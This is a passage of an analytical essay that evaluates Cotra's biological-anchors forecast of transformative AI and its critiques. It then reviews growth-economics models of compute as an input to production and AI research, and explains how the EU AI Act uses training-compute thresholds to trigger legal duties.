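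Cotra's target also differs from the engineers'. Training is a search through possible settings of a model's parameters, and her requirement is enough searching to find a transformative setting, if one exists and the search method can reach it. She acknowledged that training might get stuck among inferior settings at any scale, and partly for that reason she gave 10% to "none of these". Scaling laws contain no term for economic transformation, and none of the training runs they were fitted to produced any.

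Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a later forecasting model, comes closest to filling this gap. It treats the reducible part of the loss as a measure of how quickly an ideal judge could tell a model's text from human text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.15. The odds that a passage is the model's then grow by a factor of e^0.15 per token on average, reaching 100 to 1 after about 30 tokens. More compute lowers the loss, so the judge needs a longer passage, until a model could perhaps imitate a whole scientific paper. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives 2036 as the median date for transformative AI under Epoch's default inputs.

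This approach improves on the comparison with the brain by using a measured relationship, but that relationship covers only text. The forecaster still has to assume that a model whose papers pass for a scientist's could transform the economy, and that the curve holds far beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

### What a training budget buys

The other side of the model, affordable compute, is more familiar to economists. It is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run.

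Cotra put the price in 2020 at about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If the price halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys four times as much in 2025. The template spreadsheet that she published with her report starts from this value and from a largest training run of $1 billion in 2025:

(4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar) × (10^9 dollars) = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra made her forecast when the largest run she cited was AlphaStar's, with 10^23, and she came within about 20% of a number several thousand times larger.

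The two factors seem to have been less accurate than their product. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports figures from Cotra's August 2022 update. By then Cotra thought a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, more than nine times her original figure. Newer chips did two to three times as much computation per dollar, and large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used. Developers had also raised utilisation from about a third to a half. These changes multiply to a factor of 6 to 13.5.

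At the revised price, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $130 million. A $1 billion run would have reached 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra had apparently underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy and overestimated how much a company would spend on one run. Because these errors largely cancelled, they do not harm a forecast of compute, but they would mislead anyone who used the same model to predict investment.

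After 2025, spending in the model doubles about every two years and levels off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling that Cotra based on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. She expected a developer could spend $100 billion on a single run by 2040. A dollar would then buy 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the run could use 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the compute required every 2.5 years from 2025, the run would be equivalent to one of about 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the short-horizon median but far below the medium-horizon one.

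Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives the overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Strictly, these dates are for when someone could afford the training run, as AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn points out in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He guesses that building the model and seeing its economic effects could take up to four more years.

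### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. The brain might be very inefficient, so better-designed software could need much less computation. He also expected new ideas to change AI methods. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares this to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. On this view, a steady halving time for algorithmic progress leaves out the kind of progress that matters most.

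Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered the critique in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought most of it attacked assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI would be developed. In a separate essay, Karnofsky argued that the method is for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

An upper bound on the compute needed does not require AI to work like a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so a deliberate search with as much compute would probably succeed too, even if another search would need far less. The evolution anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, which gives anyone who had assumed it was centuries away good reason to reconsider.

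Cotra's upper bound counts the nervous systems of evolving animals but not their environment, which a simulated evolution would also need. She also mentioned that simulating the DNA of simple animals might take more compute than simulating their few neurons. More importantly, an upper bound on the requirement cannot rule out early dates. The only argument against them is that a cheap route would already have made some company rich, and that argument gets weaker as soon as companies start to spend more.

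Karnofsky's defence therefore works better for the method than for the headline date. A median of 2050 is a best guess, and readers naturally used it as one. Cotra seems to have expected this, since she asked people not to share the draft widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only its main charts. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky concedes that the method's many assumptions make it less reliable, but he still finds it the most informative forecast available.

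The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft and questioned how it combines the anchors. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he points out that when two normal distributions estimate the same quantity, Bayes' rule combines them into another normal distribution, whose mean is the average of their means weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). Cotra instead used a mixture, which is a weighted sum of the anchors' distributions.

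The choice between a mixture and the Bayesian rule matters most for early dates. If two equally credible anchors put the requirement at 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten, a mixture gives about a 19% chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough. The Bayesian rule gives a narrower distribution centred on 10^34.5 FLOP, which lowers the chance to about 2%.

Roodman's rule suits independent measurements of one quantity, such as two surveys of the same population. Cotra's anchors are closer to rival theories, because if training has to imitate a year of human experience, the estimate based on a few seconds is wrong. A mixture seems better for rival theories. It also means the final distribution can never be more certain than the weights, which no experiment had tested.

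### What other forecasters put in

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Hadshar matched some of their answers to the inputs of Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (2022 update) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
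| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with her own. The median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Many superforecasters started from current costs and added a modest amount, while Cotra worked backwards from what rich companies could afford.

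The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters answered different questions. They predicted retail chip prices, which are higher than what large companies pay, and their answer on algorithms covered only one image-recognition benchmark. Only 31 or 32 of them answered each question.

Even so, the superforecasters' forecast of the largest run was too low. Multiplying their forecast of FLOP per dollar by their forecast of spending gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the engineers' rule. Hadshar reports that by 2023, Epoch's estimates exceeded the superforecasters' figures for both price performance and the largest run, although the superforecasters had made their forecasts after Cotra and for an earlier date.

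The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so it could not test the part of the model that most influences the result. There are signs that the superforecasters would have rejected that part. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, with "transformative" meaning a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy. Agreeing about prices and spending would not have made these forecasters agree about dates.

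### The forecast after six years

Alexander's retrospective appeared in February 2026, when forecasts for human-level AI mostly ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He asked why a model that had predicted the boom in computing gave a median in the 2050s. His numbers come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared recent trends measured by Epoch AI with Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson's model had reused Cotra's requirement.

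According to these figures, the physical compute of the largest runs grew about 3.6 times a year and algorithmic progress added a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 50,000. Their growth rates for spending and price were close to the actual rates, though they had not allowed for longer training runs. They most underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year instead of 200%.

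Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute with the best methods of 2019 than it had in 2012, which meant that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

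Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since 1.7 is still well below 3.0. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while frontier methods still had much room for improvement. The 3.0 figure is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary considerably with the benchmark and the scale.

A rough calculation shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. If algorithms improved threefold each year from 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If they improved 30% a year, the figure would be only 1.9 × 10^27. Starting from 1.2 × 10^29 in mid-2025 and growing 10.7 times a year, the largest run's 2020-equivalent compute would pass Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 in late 2030. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model also gives 2030.

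Alexander notes that 2030 matches what forecasters currently expect. That is weak confirmation, because it only compares one forecast with others, some of them by people who learned to think about the question from Cotra. The retrospective tests how fast compute grew and algorithms improved, but it cannot test whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP is the right requirement. We will learn that only if a model transforms the economy or if training runs of that size fail to produce one that does.

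One of Alexander's arguments about the anchors also seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". He cites measurements by the research organisation METR to argue that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and concludes that this rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long the model waits for feedback during training. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now finish tasks lasting hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

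Critics had noticed the weak input earlier. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that its forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers. Hobbhahn, writing two years after Cotra, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also criticised the model for using single values for halving times instead of distributions, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

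Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad estimate spoiled it. One critic replied that a forecast should be judged by its answer, and that Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier AI had turned out better than Cotra's. A chain of rough guesses can work if each is only slightly off. Multiplying five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result that is off by less than a factor of five. The method fails if one of the guessed quantities has no connection to the answer. The critic saw the worms in the evolution anchor as a sign that Cotra's way of generating estimates had failed.

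Alexander had defended the anchors by arguing that the extremes cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change the forecast. The critic objected that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, there is reason to doubt the ones in the middle too. This goes a little too far, because Cotra deliberately included evolution as a route requiring a very large amount of compute, and a bound can be useful without being realistic. But it is a fair objection to giving that route a 10% weight in a best guess.

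They also disagree about whether AI methods have changed in the way Yudkowsky predicted. Since 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them use more compute on each answer. GPT-5 probably took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, little more than twice as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. The critic sees this as a change in the scaling that Cotra relied on. Alexander thinks it is too small to affect a forecast that spans so many powers of ten, and others add that long answers quickly become expensive.

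Both accounts leave Cotra's comparison between needed and affordable compute intact. According to the critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, kept that framework but dropped the biological anchors and used his own estimate of the compute needed.

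## Compute in growth economics as an input to production and research

Cotra used economics mainly to work out how large a training run a developer could afford. Growth economists also study how people use compute. In their models, compute combines with labour, machines and other inputs to produce goods, services and new ideas.

### Capital, research input and cost

The chips that run a finished model are capital, like lathes or lorries. They do work for as long as they last, and economists measure the stock by its speed in FLOP/s. Compute is also an input to research, because engineers use it to test ideas for better training methods. The developer pays to train a model before the model can do any work.

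A model's training compute measures only this last item, and the other uses can be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Two companies whose models have the same FLOP count may therefore use very different amounts of compute for research.

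### How far compute can replace labour

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is compute, L is labour and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

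Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a firm starts with one unit of each, so that output is also 1. The firm then gets ten times the compute but no more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1:

Y = (0.5 × 10^−1 + 0.5)^−1 = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5:

Y = (0.5 × 10^0.5 + 0.5)^2 ≈ 4.3

| Compute, with labour fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
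|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, because the compute term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as compute grows while the labour term stays at 0.5. Labour becomes a bottleneck. At an elasticity of 2, output keeps growing. Two economists who agree on the amount of compute can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 100 about what it will produce.

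### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson used functions of this kind in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short guide to the mathematics, lists three CES functions at the model's core, for goods and services, chip research and software research.

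The biological anchors are used to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson estimated that training it using 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP. In his main simulations, he drew the requirement from Cotra's probability distribution, with two changes. He multiplied the requirement by ten, because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build than transformative AI, and he cut the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

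Cotra had no equivalent estimate for partial automation, so Davidson chose his own figure of 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks. He called the ratio between the requirements for full and partial automation the effective FLOP gap. His best guess for it was 10,000, and he thought anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

He acknowledged that his evidence for the gap was thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, implying a factor of about 100,000. Data on people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, from which, "extrapolating heroically", he got a factor of about 100. If some tasks need training with feedback that comes after a month, and others with feedback that comes after only seconds, the gap would be more than a factor of 100,000.

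The simulation then runs in a loop. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

This determines the share of tasks that AI can do. AI then does those tasks in the wider economy and in research on chips and software, which raises all three factors and makes the next training run larger. With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does not help and about 5 years if it does.

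Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with full automation possible in 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045. Both dates are earlier than the 2053 that Davidson attributes to Cotra's model, mainly because he expected developers to spend more and AI to speed up its own development.

Davidson ranked the training requirement as the input that most affects the speed of takeoff. It also affects the date of full automation, which his model puts at 2038 with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and at 2050 with 10^39 FLOP, though he also changed the gap in these examples. The largest uncertainty in his model of economic growth therefore comes from estimates about brains and evolution, which economic data cannot correct.

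### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI took over the FLOP gap in *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the whole economy. It gives the share of tasks AI can do as

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ]

T is the effective compute needed to automate every task, Δ is the gap in powers of ten, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. The formula applies when effective compute C is between T/10^Δ and T. With less compute the share stays at f₀, and with more it is 100%.

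For example, let T be 10^36 FLOP, Δ be 4 and f₀ be 10%. A run of 10^34 FLOP is halfway across the gap on a logarithmic scale, so AI can do 55% of tasks. Each tenfold increase within the gap adds 22.5 percentage points, whether AI is learning to do bookkeeping or surgery.

In *GATE*, C is based on the largest training run, adjusted for extra inference compute, which can make up for missing training only up to a limit. The number of "digital workers" developers can deploy on a task is the compute available for it divided by the compute one worker needs. The model therefore separates which tasks AI can do from how much of each it does, and only the first depends directly on training.

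Epoch chose f₀ so that compute spending's share of the economy in the model matches its actual share. Epoch thus estimated what AI can do from what people pay for. That is a sensible starting point for a growth model, but it would miss tasks AI could already do that nobody has yet paid it to do.

In the default version, a planner who knows the whole automation curve in advance chooses how much to consume and how much to invest. An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall below 100%, but the true curve still always reaches 100%. Users can therefore see how doubts about automation would reduce investment, but not what would happen if automation did stall. They can only postpone full automation by choosing a very large T.

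Epoch also left out new kinds of tasks, data shortages and any effect of AI on research in other fields. The last omission probably makes the model's growth forecasts too low, while the assumption that the planner has perfect knowledge and faces no market failures probably makes them too high.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether such a loop could continue without more chips. They wrote progress in algorithms as

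rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, which includes AI researchers. F is a CES function, θ is a constant, φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

If the elasticity is below 1, F has a ceiling, as output did in the worked example. Progress could then explode only if φ were greater than 1, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu found this implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, only φ + λ has to be greater than 1 for an explosion, and earlier research leaves that open.

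They estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, comparing research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the period, and the companies increased compute per employee by a larger proportion than relative prices changed. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

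They then tried a specification in which researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. The number of experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute, so a given amount of research compute allows fewer of them as models grow. Measured this way, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

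| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar to the main ones. That overstates the similarity for the raw-compute version, where the estimate is 0.89, below 1 rather than above it. The standard error is about 0.1, so the data do not settle whether the true value is below 1, but they no longer support strong substitution.

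The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies, so they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds constant the number of possible experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. You's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high, though the definitions may differ.

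If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity would not change, but it could if that factor rose or fell over time. Both researchers later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The two specifications differ on how useful a FLOP is to a researcher. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, a FLOP of research compute is as useful as it was five years ago. Otherwise, it becomes less useful as frontier models use more compute. Experiments that compare results at different scales could settle this, but a company's total FLOP cannot.

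### Feedback from AI to AI research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a production function for research. They treat training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs and ask how strongly each step in the loop affects the next. They measure this with ordinary elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the supply of human labour and compute stopped growing. That happens if

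r × e × g > 1

- r is the return to research. They set it to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
- e is the increase in research effort from a slightly more capable model, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.
- g is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They assume it equals the effect of more training compute and estimate it at 6.5, which means that a tenfold increase raises the index by about 15 points.

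With these values, e has to be greater than about 0.15, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, at a time when the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but appeared to be getting stronger.

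The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs, and correcting them could shift it in either direction. They cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure is right and research effort only triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But they also think the engineers overstated their gains. If the engineers were only twice as productive, each point would have added about 4%. The paper calls the calibration very rough, and its list of data that companies could publish may be more useful than the number.

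Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers suggests. In an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until someone trains a larger model. They also give a reason for doubting that this would stop progress. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If they had to work with a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different methods.

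Spending more on AI agents that do research also has limits. In tests by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human work fell more slowly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the easy ones.

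*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements but omits training and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks. It also uses "effective compute" for the research work that chips supply, whereas Davidson uses the term for the size of a training run. Figures for effective compute are therefore not interchangeable between the two models, because one measures a flow of research work and the other measures the training that produces an AI able to do it.

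### Wages when compute can do all work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, assumes that compute can perform all economically valuable work, which is the point Davidson's simulation is meant to reach. He then studies what happens as the amount of compute grows. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms. With this definition, he needs no training requirement, but his results also don't give a date for AGI.

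He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck tasks but may leave some supplementary ones to people. According to Fortune (2026), AI would be able to do these remaining tasks, but they would not be important enough to justify the compute.

In the long run, output depends linearly on compute and labour. A simplified version is

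Y = m(Q + hL)

where Q is the amount of compute, L is the number of workers, h is the compute needed to reproduce one worker's output, and m is the output from each unit of compute. An extra worker adds as much as h units of compute, so the wage is m × h. Labour's share of income is hL/(Q + hL). When there is just enough compute to reproduce the whole workforce, workers receive half of all income. When there is 99 times as much, they receive 1%.

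In this version, wages stay level while income from compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero, as in Restrepo's full model. How people fare would depend heavily on who owns the chips.

At Cotra's revised price for 2025, an hour of computing at Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed costs only about 95 cents. This is not a forecast of wages, because chips that could do any job would be far more valuable than chips are now. The wage in Restrepo's model depends on what else the compute could produce, which today's rental price doesn't measure.

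### From training FLOP to the value of work

Davidson and Epoch both assume a curve relating training compute to automation. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured a related effect, that of training compute on workers' productivity. In a preregistered online experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each using one of 13 language models or working without one. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades improved by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones.

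On Merali's trend, the 64-fold increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would raise earnings per minute by about 31%. He suggests that further scaling could raise US productivity by at least 6.9% over ten years. The experiment is good evidence that the engineers' count of training compute has some connection to economic value, at least in translation. But if the models with more compute were also newer, part of the trend may come from better data and methods.

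The experiment cannot test the automation curve, because the translators were still doing the job. Extending Merali's trend across Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would raise their earnings per minute by about 82%. Over the same gap, Davidson has AI go from automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Both could be right, because a tool might make translators steadily more productive until it could do the job without them, and no one could predict that point from their earnings before it.

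Davidson's curve yields a testable prediction. At the recent growth rates in Crox's assessment, the effective compute of the largest run would reach 10^32 FLOP in the first half of 2028. AI should then be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, worth about $10 trillion a year by Davidson's estimate if companies used it wherever it was profitable. But if algorithms improve by only 30% a year, it would not reach that level of compute until 2032. A missed date would not refute the curve on its own, because its defenders could blame the conversion into effective compute.

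### Bottleneck tasks

Even a correct curve would not show how much output rises. Suppose AI does a share x of all tasks and workers move to the rest. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − x) times as many workers, so output rises by at least that factor. If AI labour were unlimited, the most it could rise by is

(1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1)

Davidson guessed that ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The ceiling is much lower if tasks are harder to substitute or if workers cannot change jobs:

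| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0.67, workers move | σ = 0.67, workers stay | σ = 0.2, workers move | σ = 0.2, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 1.8 |

If 90% of tasks were automated, output could rise a thousandfold or not even double. This is a serious objection to inferring economic growth directly from training FLOP, and the modellers accept it enough to include bottlenecks in their models. Davidson also assumed that neither AI nor people can do the work of machines and equipment. He estimated, in what he called a "wild guess", that unlimited AI with no additional machines would raise output only about sixfold.

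They reply that bottlenecks move. As training runs grow, AI takes over the tasks that were holding back output, and people concentrate on whatever is left. Epoch models both workers who change jobs freely and workers who never do, and says the difference typically has only a modest effect on the path of output. That is surprising given the numbers in the table, but automation in *GATE* continues past 90%. Restrepo goes further, since growth in his model does not depend on any of the tasks still left to people.

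These replies assume that enough compute can eventually do every essential task. If it cannot, growth has a ceiling, though perhaps a very high one. Suppose 1% of tasks always needed a person. Even with an elasticity of 0.2, output could rise more than 300-fold if everyone could do those tasks and machines were not scarce. The bottleneck objection is therefore stronger against endless acceleration than against a very large increase in output. It is strongest if most people could not do the remaining tasks.

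### Slow adoption

AI may be able to do a task for years before anyone uses it for that task. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs had been more than tripling each year.

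Davidson allowed for part of this in his definitions. He counted a task only if companies could profitably hand it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. But his simulation has no delay between developing AI and using it, and he conceded that its figures for economic growth were therefore too high. He expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where companies do not have to win over customers and face fewer regulations. He also thought companies might adopt more capable AI faster. After allowing for delays and other practical difficulties, he kept his median estimate for takeoff at about three years but gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 20.

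This argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI could speed up its own development, but a weaker defence of the link to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while most firms notice little change.

Slow adoption could still hold back AI research if it left developers short of money for chips. So far it has not necessarily had this effect, because developers pay for much of their compute with outside investment instead of revenue. METR, where Whitfill and Cunningham work, wants models like theirs to forecast how capable AI will become (METR 2026). Such forecasts now depend partly on how long investors will keep funding training runs before most firms see any benefit.

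## Compute in law as a trigger for duties

Lawmakers use training compute, which developers can estimate before a model's release, to decide who must take extra precautions. They usually set a compute threshold, a level above which legal duties apply or the law presumes they do. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea chose 10^26.

### How the EU presumption works

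Under the EU's AI Act, extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the whole EU market. Capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can check that before training, so Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its cumulative compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Cumulative compute is a legal quantity with counting rules specific to the Act.

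The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A company has to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep counting, because any further training on the same model adds to the total.

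A company whose model has systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply even if the company releases the model under an open-source licence. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The company can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that the model will not be among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its own safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats those measures as part of what the Act requires. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

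The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the criteria include the number of users, how well the model scales and what tools it can use. Six months after the designation, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider.

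The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to do so.

The EU keeps the FLOP count separate from the capabilities it stands for by letting companies rebut their classification and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Star expected regulators to try to make the loose and exact versions of a boundary object equivalent, but the EU has not done so. Rebuttal is the more reliable correction, because a company above the threshold has a strong incentive to challenge a mistake, while a dangerous model below it carries no extra duties until the Commission notices it.

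The threshold also stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone amends it, but the Commission says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact rises as the most advanced models improve. GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP put it at the frontier in 2023. A new model trained with the same amount of compute would now be far behind Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, but the presumption would still apply to it.

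### What counts as cumulative compute

The Commission's general rule is that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

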